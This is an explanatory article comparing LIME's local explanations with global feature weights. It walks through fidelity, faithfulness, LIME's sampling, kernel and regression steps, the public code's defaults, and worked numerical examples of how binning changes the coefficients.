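# LIME explanations compared with global feature weights

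## What a feature weight claims about a model

A feature weight is a number that describes how one input of a machine-learning model affects its output. These models learn from past examples to predict something, such as the price of a house or whether a borrower will repay. Many combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the formula, so engineers compute weights after training to summarize what the model does. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which produces a new set of weights for each prediction that somebody wants to understand, whereas global methods produce one set for the whole model.

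People act on feature weights. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must send the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal for choosing those reasons from the contributions of the model's features. If the weights are wrong, the applicant could end up paying down a debt that the model never used. Whether a weight is wrong depends on what it is supposed to describe, and there are at least three possibilities.

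### Three questions about one house price

Take a model that predicts house prices. The model is the trained system under explanation, and the person explaining it can only give it inputs and read its outputs. A real one might be a neural network with thousands of parameters, but a formula that a reader can check by hand will do. Suppose the model computes

price = 30,000 + 2,500 × floor area + 20,000 × bathrooms

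with area in square metres and the price in dollars. The query, meaning the single input whose prediction somebody wants to understand, is a house of 120 square metres with two bathrooms. The model prices it at 370,000 dollars. Which feature matters more?

If "matters" means how far the output moves when a feature changes slightly, which feature matters more depends on the units. With area in square metres, bathrooms seem to matter more, because one more bathroom adds 20,000 dollars to the output and one more square metre adds 2,500. With area in units of ten square metres, its weight becomes 25,000, which is larger than the weight for bathrooms, although the model is the same. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which concerns neural networks in geoscience, calls this quantity sensitivity and notes that its units are units of output per unit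 of input.

Features can instead be compared by their contributions to this particular prediction. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so area contributed 300,000 dollars and bathrooms 40,000. Both figures are in dollars, so they can be compared directly, and area's is larger. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example, in which a formula forecasts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds more to the forecast if it goes into the second investment. Yet for someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000.

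Slope and contribution can also differ in nonlinear models. Another example from the geoscience paper is the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) with both inputs at zero. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but the x₁ term adds nothing to the output and the x₂ term adds 1.

A contribution also depends on a point of comparison. Weight times value implicitly compares the house with one that has zero square metres and no bathrooms. For a linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, instead use weight × (value − average). If the average house has 115 square metres and one bathroom, area now contributes 12,500 dollars and bathrooms 20,000, so the order reverses again. Both calculations are valid, but they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such methods and conclude that all of them rely on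 assumptions. They want researchers to report five choices, including the point of comparison.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a model relies on a feature over all inputs. They scramble the feature, so that each house gets the floor area of some other house, and divide the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the error doubles. Suppose our model is typically off by 50,000 dollars, in a way unrelated to either feature, and that the standard deviation is 40 square metres for floor area and 0.5 for the number of bathrooms. Scrambling area then multiplies the mean squared error by 9, while scrambling bathrooms multiplies it by 1.08. The model as a whole relies much more on area, even though bathrooms did more to set this particular house apart from the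 average one.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that in a linear model, a feature with a large coefficient has high global importance but can contribute almost nothing to the prediction for an input where its value is near zero. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) treats global importance as the predictive power a feature adds, which depends on the other features already present because features overlap. For example, the number of rooms in a house is much less informative once the floor area is known.

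Reliance on a feature is also a property of the particular model rather than of houses. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici stress that two models may predict equally well while relying on quite different features.

### Local weights, global weights and surrogates

Global weights are one set of feature weights for every query, such as 2,500 dollars per square metre for any house whatever. Local weights are separate for each query. In the linear formula above the two kinds of slope coincide. They part when the model bends. If it adds 4,000 dollars per square metre up to 100 square metres and 1,000 beyond that, the local weight of area is 4,000 for a flat of 70 square metres and 1,000 for a villa of 200. A global weight has to be a single number, perhaps 2,500, which is wrong for both. (Readers who turn to Ancona and colleagues should know that they use the words differently. They call slopes "local"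 and contributions "global", though both describe a single input.)

Many methods get their weights from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original model's outputs. For example, a linear formula can be a surrogate for a neural network that predicts house prices. A global surrogate is fitted to imitate the network on all houses, while a local one is fitted for a single query. LIME fits a local surrogate by running the original model on many altered versions of the query.

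Three words describe how good the result is.

- Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. A surrogate that comes within 5,000 dollars of the model on every house in a town has high fidelity for that town.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which feature weights reflect what the model actually uses. If the model ignores the colour of the front door, faithful weights give the colour zero.
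- Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or changes the query slightly. A weight for area that comes out at 2,500 on one run and 2,450 on the next is stable, and one that comes out at 2,500 and then at −300 is not.

All three are distinct from accuracy. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) notes that a surrogate can reproduce the model's errors perfectly well, so fidelity and real-world accuracy have to be assessed separately. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can be about equally faithful to a model in two settings but less accurate than the model in one and more accurate in the other. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate captured about 65% of the variation in those outputs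 in the middle range, and about as much in the richest tenth, which the network had not seen in training. It predicted the true prices clearly worse than the network did in the middle range, but better in the richest tenth.

### Why matching the outputs is not enough

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that the literature uses both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation captures the model's behaviour. It helps to use "fidelity" for how closely a surrogate matches the model's outputs and "faithfulness" for whether it identifies the features the model uses, because a surrogate can match the outputs perfectly and still point to the wrong features.

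Suppose every house in the data has exactly one room per 20 square metres, and the model prices houses at 2,500 dollars per square metre without using the number of rooms. One surrogate has weights of +5,000 on area and −50,000 on rooms. Another has −2,500 on area and +100,000 on rooms. For a house of 80 square metres and four rooms, both surrogates and the model give 200,000 dollars. They also agree on every other house in the data, because any surrogate fits exactly if its area weight plus one twentieth of its room weight equals 2,500. Both surrogates therefore have perfect fidelity, even though their weights have opposite signs on both features. Neither is faithful, because each gives rooms a large weight and the model does not use rooms at all.

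For a house that breaks the pattern, with 80 square metres and six rooms, the model still returns 200,000, but the first surrogate returns 100,000 and the second 400,000. The definition of fidelity therefore has to specify the inputs. Choosing them is awkward, because the surrogates differ on houses of a kind that the data do not contain, and it isn't obvious that anyone should care how a model behaves on those.

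In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove the general point with two perfectly correlated features, then show that it affects people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and three sets of if-then rules that imitated it with fidelities between 97% and 99%. Law students saw either the model or one of the imitations and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the real model, 9% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an imitation that used prior jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. The groups had only about ten people each, and the researchers designed the rules to mislead, but the differences in fidelity were too small to explain the gap.

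A surrogate can also give weight to a feature that the model does not use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS, found that the surrogate depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate could use race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS does not explicitly use it.

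Even when features are not perfectly correlated, surrogates that fit a model about equally well can give different features the largest weight. Burger fitted local linear surrogates to a model of personal income for 250 people in US census data, and varied only how the inputs for the fit were drawn. Across five sampling procedures, the average squared difference between the surrogates' and the model's predictions, measured on similar people held back for testing, stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Yet shuffling the values within columns changed which feature had the largest weight in 16% to 20% of cases, and drawing a second sample by the original procedure changed it in 8%.

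Chen and colleagues think that whether an explanation should credit a feature the model doesn't use depends on the explanation's purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. They then computed two versions of Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a total among contributors. The version that accounts for correlations in the data gave body mass index some of the credit, and the version that breaks those correlations gave it none. They argue that the first version is better for a biologist looking for relevant genes, and the second for a borrower who has been refused a loan. In their lending data, resetting the top-ranked features to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default far more when the ranking credited only features that the model used. The borrower needs an explanation that is faithful in the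 sense defined above.

There is no single way to measure an explanation's faithfulness. Suppose a model labels a house expensive if it has a pool or a sea view, and an explanation for a house with both names only the pool. The explanation passes a test of sufficiency because the label stands when everything except the pool is removed. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, which requires the prediction to drop when the pool is removed, because the house still has the view. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures, and a third that checks predicted against observed changes in the output, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They don't regard this as measurement error. The measures test different claims about the model, and someone has to justify the choice among them for the use at hand. A finding that LIME is more or less faithful than global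 weights is therefore relative to the test used.

### Nearest-neighbour classification

The best-known direct comparison of LIME with global weights, from 2019, rests on an old and simple technique. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a class to a new input by finding the k most similar examples in a stored dataset and taking the commonest class among them. With k = 1 it copies the class of the single closest example. Feature weights come in through the measure of similarity:

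distance² = w₁ × (difference in feature 1)² + w₂ × (difference in feature 2)²

In this example, area and bathrooms are scaled from 0 to 1. House A has the same area as the query house but differs by 0.4 in bathrooms, and the model classifies it as cheap. House B has the same number of bathrooms but differs by 0.2 in area, and the model classifies it as expensive. With equal weights of 1, B is closer (0.2 against 0.4), so the classifier predicts "expensive". Raising area's weight to 9 increases B's distance to 0.6, so A is closer and the prediction changes to "cheap".

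*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) surveys systems that explain a neural network's predictions by showing similar cases. These systems extract feature weights from the network, retrieve the stored cases nearest to the query under those weights, and show them to the user. For example, they explain a predicted house price by showing similar houses that had similar prices. The same method can test the weights. If the weights capture what the network uses, the network should treat the retrieved cases like the query, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using those weights should tend to predict the same class as the network.

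### Why local weights should win

Ribeiro and colleagues argued that LIME should do better on such tests because its local weights should describe a single prediction more faithfully than global weights do. An explanation of one prediction has to match how the model behaves near that input, and features that matter globally may not matter there, or the reverse. Whether a building has a lift might have little effect on prices across a whole housing market but a large effect on the price of a fifth-floor flat. The researchers granted that an explanation faithful to the model everywhere would also be faithful at each point, but said that for a complex model, nobody knows how to find one that people can still understand.

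Keane and Kenny describe earlier work by a Korean group in which local weights, specific to each query, retrieved cases markedly better than global weights did. However, that technique learned its weights for retrieval rather than extracting them from a network that was already making the predictions, so it shows how well local weights can perform at their best.

The argument establishes that a model's true local behaviour can differ from its overall behaviour, but not that LIME's estimate of the local behaviour, which comes from a limited number of altered inputs, is closer to the true local behaviour than a global average is. Only measurement can settle that. Where the model is nearly linear, its local behaviour varies little, and the estimate can only add noise. Where the model curves sharply, a local estimate could improve more on the global average, but a small linear surrogate may fit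 badly.

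## Fitting a LIME explanation for one prediction

LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues designed it, fits its local surrogate in six steps: choose interpretable features, draw perturbed samples (altered versions of the query), run the model on them, weight them by proximity to the query, select K features, and fit a weighted regression. The order is the same for text, images and tables, but the details differ. The public code also departs from the 2016 paper at several steps, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce a published explanation.

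### Choosing the interpretable features

A model's inputs often mean little to a person. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which represent words as long lists of numbers, and an image classifier typically works on three colour values for every pixel. LIME therefore fits its surrogate on interpretable features, each of which is a yes/no statement about the query. Every statement is true of the query, so the query becomes a row of ones. A perturbed sample becomes a row of ones and zeros.

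For text, each distinct word is one feature. An advertisement that reads "great location but damp and noisy" has six features, one of which is "the word *damp* is present". A word that occurs twice still counts as one feature by default. According to LIME's documentation, users can instead give each occurrence its own feature, and should do so only if the model takes word order into account.

For images, the features are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes quickshift, the default algorithm for finding them. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and looks for the places where these points are densest. An example image in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) has 84 superpixels.

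Tables need an extra step because the interpretable features must be yes-or-no, and a floor area of 120 square metres is a number. The public code splits each numerical column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training values. If the cuts for floor area fall at 80, 110 and 150 square metres, the interpretable feature for a house of 120 square metres is "floor area is between 110 and 150". For a column of categories, such as the district, the feature is "same district as the query".

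Not every program does this. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that the package localModel chooses the ranges separately for each query, while iml uses no ranges at all. Two implementations of LIME can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction.

The choice of features limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The model responds to the tone of the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can explain its prediction.

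### Drawing perturbed samples and running the model

LIME draws a perturbed sample by switching some of the ones to zeros, then builds an input that matches the new row so the model can process it.

For text, the public code picks a number between one and the number of distinct words, then deletes that many words at random. The advertisement might become "great location but and". *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version that replaces each removed word with a placeholder for an unknown word. The public code does this only if the user has given each occurrence of a word its own feature. The two procedures differ for a model that reads words in order, because deleting a word brings its neighbours together, while a placeholder keeps them apart.

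For images, the code masks each superpixel with a probability of one half. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the masked regions. The code now fills each one with its own mean colour by default, though *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* notes that users can choose a fixed colour such as black. The fill colour affects the weights. A patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same when filled with its mean colour, so the model's output will hardly change and the patch will get a weight near zero, even if the model relies on the sky.

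For tabular data, the code draws each column's value in two stages. It first picks one of the four ranges, with probabilities that match the training data, so each has about a one in four chance. It then draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that range, using the mean and standard deviation of the training values there. The interpretable feature is 1 if the range contains the query's value and 0 otherwise. A sample with a 1 for floor area therefore usually has a different area from the query's 120 square metres, such as 143.

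Garreau and von Luxburg stress that the code draws every column independently, so the samples lose any correlation between columns in the training data. If large houses have more rooms, the samples will still include tiny houses with nine rooms. The model has to predict prices for these houses, and LIME fits the surrogate to those predictions.

With the default ranges, LIME's samples for tables spread over all the training data rather than clustering around the query, as a reader of the 2016 paper would expect them to. On average, they share the query's range on only about a quarter of the features. The documentation is easy to misread on this point. It describes an option, `sample_around_instance`, that centres the bell curve on the query instead of on the column's mean, which is the default. In *lime tabular*, the code file for tables, this option takes effect only when the user has turned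 the ranges off.

The model then runs on every sample. For a classifier, LIME records the probability of one class, so a user who wants to understand several classes gets a separate explanation for each. The 2016 paper also allows a yes or no as the output, but the code for tabular data stops with an error if a classifier returns class labels without probabilities.

Running the model usually takes most of the time, so the total depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training set. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction of a random forest that averaged 1,000 decision trees, which took less than 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's neural network for images, took about 10 minutes.

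### Computing proximity weights

Since samples can land far from the query, LIME gives each one a proximity weight before fitting anything. The formula in the paper is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the query, z is the perturbed sample, D is a distance between them, and σ is the kernel width. This function is called an exponential kernel. A sample identical to the query has a weight of 1. At a distance of one kernel width the weight is 0.37, and at two it is 0.02.

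The public code takes the square root of this expression, which gives

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / (2σ²))

At a distance of one kernel width, the weight is now 0.61. Anyone who copies a width from a paper that uses the first formula has to divide it by √2 (about 1.41) to get the same weights from the code.

The distance depends on the type of data. For text, the code uses cosine distance, which measures the angle between two rows of numbers. Because the query is a row of ones, the distance simplifies to

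D = 1 − √(share of words kept)

The advertisement that keeps four of its six words is at a cosine distance of 0.18. The default width for text is 25, but *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) explains that the code multiplies cosine distances by 100, so the width is equivalent to 0.25 on the original scale. The advertisement's proximity weight is therefore 0.76. A text that has lost half its words gets 0.50, and an empty one gets 0.0003.

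For images, the paper proposes straight-line distance, but the code again uses cosine distance. It doesn't multiply the distance by 100, and the default width is 0.25, so an image with half its superpixels masked also gets a weight of 0.50.

For tables, the code uses straight-line distance between the rows of ones and zeros. The squared distance is the number of features on which the sample falls outside the query's range. This measure is crude, since if the query is a house of 149 square metres, a house of 111 counts as the same size, but one of 151 counts as different because the cut at 150 separates them.

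Sources disagree about the default width for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. The code in *lime tabular* computes 0.75 × √d, and the official documentation agrees with the code. For ten features, the two expressions give 2.74 and 2.37. The difference shows up most in samples that miss the query's range on every feature, which get a weight of 0.51 under the first and 0.41 under the second, however many features there are. The theorems of Garreau and von Luxburg hold for any width, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine them, but anyone who wants to reproduce the defaults should use 0.75 × √d. (Whether a neighbourhood in which the least similar samples still have a weight of 0.41 deserves to be called local is a separate matter.)

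### The objective and the weighted fit

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation in general terms as the solution of an optimization problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models, such as linear formulas or small decision trees. L measures how badly g imitates f on the perturbed samples, with each sample weighted by π. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" selects the g that makes the total in brackets smallest, and that g is ξ(x), the explanation of the query x. The definition balances fidelity near the query against simplicity, but it does not specify which simple models G contains.

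In practice, the researchers use linear surrogates. The surrogate's output for a sample is then the sum of the weights of the features that are switched on, and the code adds an intercept, a constant that is the surrogate's output when every feature is off. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all perturbed samples. The model receives the full input z, while the surrogate receives only z′, the corresponding row of ones and zeros. If a sample has a proximity weight of 0.5, and the model returns 0.6 for it while the surrogate returns 0.5, the sample adds 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.005 to the loss.

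The researchers keep the explanation short by setting Ω to zero for surrogates that use at most K features and to infinity for all others. With this hard limit, solving the problem exactly would take too much computation. There are about 2.8 trillion ways to choose 10 superpixels out of 84, and each would need its own fit.

The paper's shortcut, K-LASSO, selects the features first and then fits their weights. The Lasso is regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. A heavy penalty makes every weight zero, and as the penalty falls, features gain nonzero weights. LIME uses this process to pick K features. It then discards the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has made too small, and refits the selected features by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize L.

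By default, the public code selects features without the Lasso, although users can choose it. If K is 6 or less, the code adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. If K is larger, it fits all the features at once and keeps the K features with the largest absolute weights. The default K for text and tables is 10, so the code usually uses the second procedure. For images the limit is 100,000 superpixels, so in practice the code keeps them all.

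The code's final fit also differs slightly from the paper's in using ridge regression instead of plain least squares. This adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ = 1 by default. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the effect of the penalty by explaining a linear model 100 times with 5,000 samples per run. Setting λ = 1 gave virtually the same results as no penalty, while λ = 1,000 visibly pulled the weights towards zero. They add that the default penalty begins to matter when the kernel width is small, because the proximity weights, and therefore the whole loss, are then close to zero.

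The K selected features and their weights form the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues show one for a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. For a photograph of an acoustic guitar, Inception assigned a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar" and 0.24 to "acoustic guitar". The superpixels with positive weight for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggests why the network confused the two.

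### Default settings

The settings below apply to anyone who runs the public code without changing anything. The letter d stands for the number of columns.

| Setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is 1 if | the word is present | the superpixel is unmasked | the value is in the query's range |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine × 100 | cosine | straight-line |
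| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √d |
| Features kept (K) | 10 | all, in practice | 10 |
| Ridge penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other packages have their own defaults. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, draws 50 samples unless the user sets another number. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the public code, has a default kernel width of 25 for tables. The public code uses that width for text, where distances run up to 100. In a table with ten columns, a width of 25 gives a weight of 0.992 to a sample that falls outside the query's range in all ten, so near and distant samples count almost equally. A study that reports using "LIME with default settings" should name the package.

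### One fit worked by hand

To illustrate the regression with two features, suppose a model gives the probability that a house is expensive. The interpretable features are whether the floor area and the number of bathrooms are in the same ranges as the query's. LIME draws one sample of each combination. The model returns 0.9 when both features are on, 0.6 when only area is on, 0.3 when only bathrooms is on, and 0.2 when both are off. The proximity weights, in the same order, are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which the formula in LIME's code gives for a kernel width of about 0.85.

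Write b for the intercept, w₁ for the weight of area and w₂ for the weight of bathrooms. Without a ridge penalty, the loss is

L = 1 × (0.9 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − b − w₁)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − b − w₂)² + 0.25 × (0.2 − b)²

At the minimum, a small change in b, w₁ or w₂ leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives three equations:

2.25b + 1.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 1.4

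1.5b + 1.5w₁ + w₂ = 1.2

1.5b + w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 1.05

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives w₁ − w₂ = 0.3. The full solution is b = 0.111, w₁ = 0.533 and w₂ = 0.233. At the query, where both features are on, the surrogate's prediction is b + w₁ + w₂ = 0.878 (using unrounded coefficients), compared with the model's 0.9.

If all four samples count equally, the solution becomes b = 0.15, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2. The two surrogates compare with the model as follows.

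| Area | Bathrooms | Model | Surrogate with proximity weights | Surrogate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.878 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.644 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.15 |

With equal weights, the surrogate is off by 0.05 everywhere. Proximity weights reduce the error at the query to 0.022 but raise it to 0.089 at the farthest sample.

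The coefficients change because the effect of each feature depends on the other. Switching area on raises the model's output by 0.6 if bathrooms is on, but only by 0.4 if it is off. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for area, so it averages the two effects. With equal weights, the average is 0.5. With proximity weights, the 0.6 gets twice the weight of the 0.4 because it comes from samples closer to the query, and the average rises to 0.533. Similarly, the effect of bathrooms is 0.3 with area on and 0.1 with it off, and its coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.233. With a much smaller kernel width, the coefficients would approach 0.6 and 0.3, the effects of changing one feature at a time starting from the query.

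If the model had returned 0 instead of 0.2 with both features off, the effect of area would have been 0.6 whether bathrooms was on or off, and the effect of bathrooms would have been 0.3 whether area was on or off. A linear formula would then have fit the model without error, with the same coefficients for every choice of proximity weights. So the kernel width affects an explanation only to the extent that a linear formula cannot fit the model on the samples. If the coefficients change a lot with the width, the model is not close to linear in these features.

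One difference between a real run and this example is the effect of the ridge penalty. With only four samples, a penalty of 1 would shrink the coefficients to a third of their size, or 0.178 and 0.078. With 1,250 copies of each sample, or 5,000 samples in all, the same penalty would lower the coefficient of area only from 0.533 to 0.532. Cutting the number of samples to about 50 to save time, without changing the penalty, would lower that coefficient to 0.46.

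The four combinations also don't occur equally often. With four ranges per column, samples that miss both of the query's ranges outnumber those that match both by about nine to one, and every sample counts in the fit. If the model's outputs stayed the same, the default kernel width for two columns would give coefficients of about 0.47 and 0.17, which are further from the effects at the query than the coefficients from four equally weighted samples.

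## Reading the coefficients LIME returns

LIME draws its perturbed samples at random, so two runs on the same query return slightly different coefficients. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values that depend only on the model, the query, the training data and LIME's settings. Understanding what a coefficient means requires knowing these values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated them in *Explaining the Explainer* for linear models and a simplified version of LIME for tables. Their later analysis covers the default version for tables and any model with bounded outputs.

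### The limit for tables

In default tabular LIME, an interpretable feature is on when a sample's value falls in the same range as the query's. The limit that Garreau and von Luxburg prove is a combination of two expected values, which rearranges to

coefficient = average output with the feature on − average output with it off

where both averages run over the perturbed samples, weighted by proximity. The four-sample house example worked by hand earlier fits this formula. The weighted average output was 0.8 with area on and 0.267 with area off, and the difference is 0.533, the coefficient that the regression gave.

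The formula is this simple because LIME draws every column independently. The proximity weight is also a product of one factor per column, which is 1 if the column is in the query's range and q = exp(−1/(2σ²)) otherwise. Weighting the samples therefore makes the query's range more common in each column but creates no correlation between columns. When the features in a regression are uncorrelated, each coefficient is the same as if its feature were the only one. With a single yes/no feature, the best-fitting line passes through the two averages.

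If the model does not use a feature, its average output is the same whether that feature is on or off, so the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on wine-quality data with a model that left out six of the features. All six got coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise. The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so the explanation of a random forest is the average of its trees' explanations, including any faults.

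The proof leaves out the ridge penalty and feature selection, and it applies only to queries within the range of the training data. Its bound on sample size is also very loose. For ten features, four ranges and outputs between 0 and 1, it requires more than 10²⁰ samples to bring the error below 0.1 with 95% probability. But in tests on linear models with 10 and 20 features, the average coefficients over 100 runs with the default 5,000 samples closely matched the predicted ones.

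### Deriving the linear case

Suppose the model is linear and λ is its weight for the feature in question. Let m be the feature's average value among samples in the query's range, and m′ its average among the other samples.

When the feature is on, the average output is λm plus the average of the other terms. When it is off, the average output is λm′ plus the same average, because the columns are independent. The difference is λ(m − m′).

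It remains to find m′. The samples outside the query's range fall into each of the other ranges equally often, and the proximity weight multiplies all of them by the same factor q. So m′ is the plain average of the other ranges' means, and

coefficient = λ × (mean of the query's range − average of the other ranges' means)

Garreau and von Luxburg write the result for p ranges as

coefficient = λ × 1/(p − 1) × Σ (m − m_b)

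where the sum runs over all p ranges and m_b is the mean of range b. The query's own range adds m − m = 0 to the sum. The other p − 1 terms, divided by p − 1, give m minus the average of the other means, so the two expressions agree.

The formula does not include the kernel width, so default LIME gives a linear model the same coefficients at any width, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty.

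Garreau and von Luxburg consider it a good property that the coefficient is proportional to λ. If the model's weight for floor area doubles, LIME's coefficient for it doubles too. But the multiplier in brackets differs between features, so two features' coefficients may not have the same ratio as their slopes, or even the same order.

### One function and five sets of numbers

Suppose a model computes f = 3x₁ + x₂, and both features are distributed uniformly between −10 and 10. For the query x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, the model outputs 12.

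With five ranges, the cuts fall at −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the range means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The query's x₁ lies in the middle range, whose mean is 0. The other four means also average 0, so the coefficient of x₁ is 3 × (0 − 0) = 0. The query's x₂ lies in the top range, whose mean is 8. The other four means average −2, so the coefficient of x₂ is 1 × (8 − (−2)) = 10.

With the default four ranges, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. x₁ lies in the third range, and the other three means average −0.83, so its coefficient is 3 × (2.5 + 0.83) = 10. The coefficient of x₂ is 7.5 + 2.5 = 10, as before. Changing the number of ranges has moved x₁ from irrelevant to tied for the largest coefficient, although the model and the query are the same.

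A user can also turn the ranges off. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that a coefficient is then a local slope per standard deviation of the training data. The standard deviation here is 5.77, so the coefficients are 17.3 for x₁ and 5.8 for x₂.

| Numbers | x₁ | x₂ | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 3 | 1 | How much does the output rise if the feature rises by one unit? |
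| Contributions | 3 | 9 | How much does the query's value add, compared with a value of zero? |
| LIME, five ranges | 0 | 10 | How much higher is the output, on average, in the query's fifth of the data than in the rest? |
| LIME, four ranges | 10 | 10 | How much higher is it in the query's quarter than in the rest? |
| LIME, ranges off | 17.3 | 5.8 | How much does the output rise if the feature rises by one standard deviation? |

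Every row is correct for what it measures. The zero in the third row means that samples with x₁ between −2 and 2 have the same average output as samples with x₁ outside that range. Reading it as a slope would wrongly suggest that changing x₁ has no effect, when the output rises by 3 for every unit increase in x₁.

Default LIME's coefficients are the closest to the contributions. For a linear model, each coefficient equals λ × (range mean − overall mean) × p/(p − 1). This is the contribution measured from the average, except that it uses the range's mean instead of the query's own value and is slightly inflated. Narrower ranges reduce the difference. With 25 ranges, the coefficients in this example would be 2.5 and 9.2, near the contributions of 3 and 9. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest more ranges, or none, to anyone who thinks the query's exact value matters. But with 25 ranges, only about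 200 of the 5,000 samples would share the query's range on a given feature, so the estimates would be noisier. With no ranges, the coefficients measure slopes instead of contributions.

### Vanishing coefficients and jumps

Garreau and von Luxburg showed that important features can disappear from a LIME explanation, using a linear model of ten features, all uniform on [−10, 10]. For the same model and query, dividing each feature into four ranges gave clearly nonzero coefficients, but with five ranges every coefficient was near zero. They object that the choice of ranges should not remove a meaningful feature from an explanation.

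With the default four ranges, LIME can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature the model uses if the data are skewed. Suppose the cuts for floor area fall at 80, 110 and 150 square metres, and the samples in the four ranges average 65, 95, 130 and 230, where a few mansions raise the last average. For a house of 120 square metres, the mean of its range is 130, and the other three means also average 130. LIME then gives floor area a coefficient of zero, even if the model adds 2,500 dollars to the predicted price for every square metre.

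In the simplified LIME of 2020, a feature's coefficient can be zero for a different reason. Garreau and von Luxburg computed the proximity weights from the actual distance between sample and query, rather than from the rows of ones and zeros. These weights shift the centre of the weighted samples away from the average of the data and towards the query. At one particular kernel width, the centre may fall exactly in the middle of the query's range. The samples inside and outside the range then have the same average, so the coefficient is zero. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight unused features, a width of 1 gave coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equal in size. A width of 0.53 gave the second feature a coefficient of about zero. This does not happen to linear models in the default version, because the width has no effect on their coefficients.

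Ranges also make explanations change abruptly at the cuts. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two queries in the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, because the procedure doesn't depend on where in each range a query lies. In the example with four ranges, x₁ gets a coefficient of 10 whether its value is 0.1 or 4.9, although the contributions are 0.3 and 14.7. If x₁ moves from 0.01 to −0.01, it crosses a cut and its coefficient changes from 10 to −10, while the model's output changes by only 0.06. The default always places a cut at the median, so these abrupt changes can occur at typical values.

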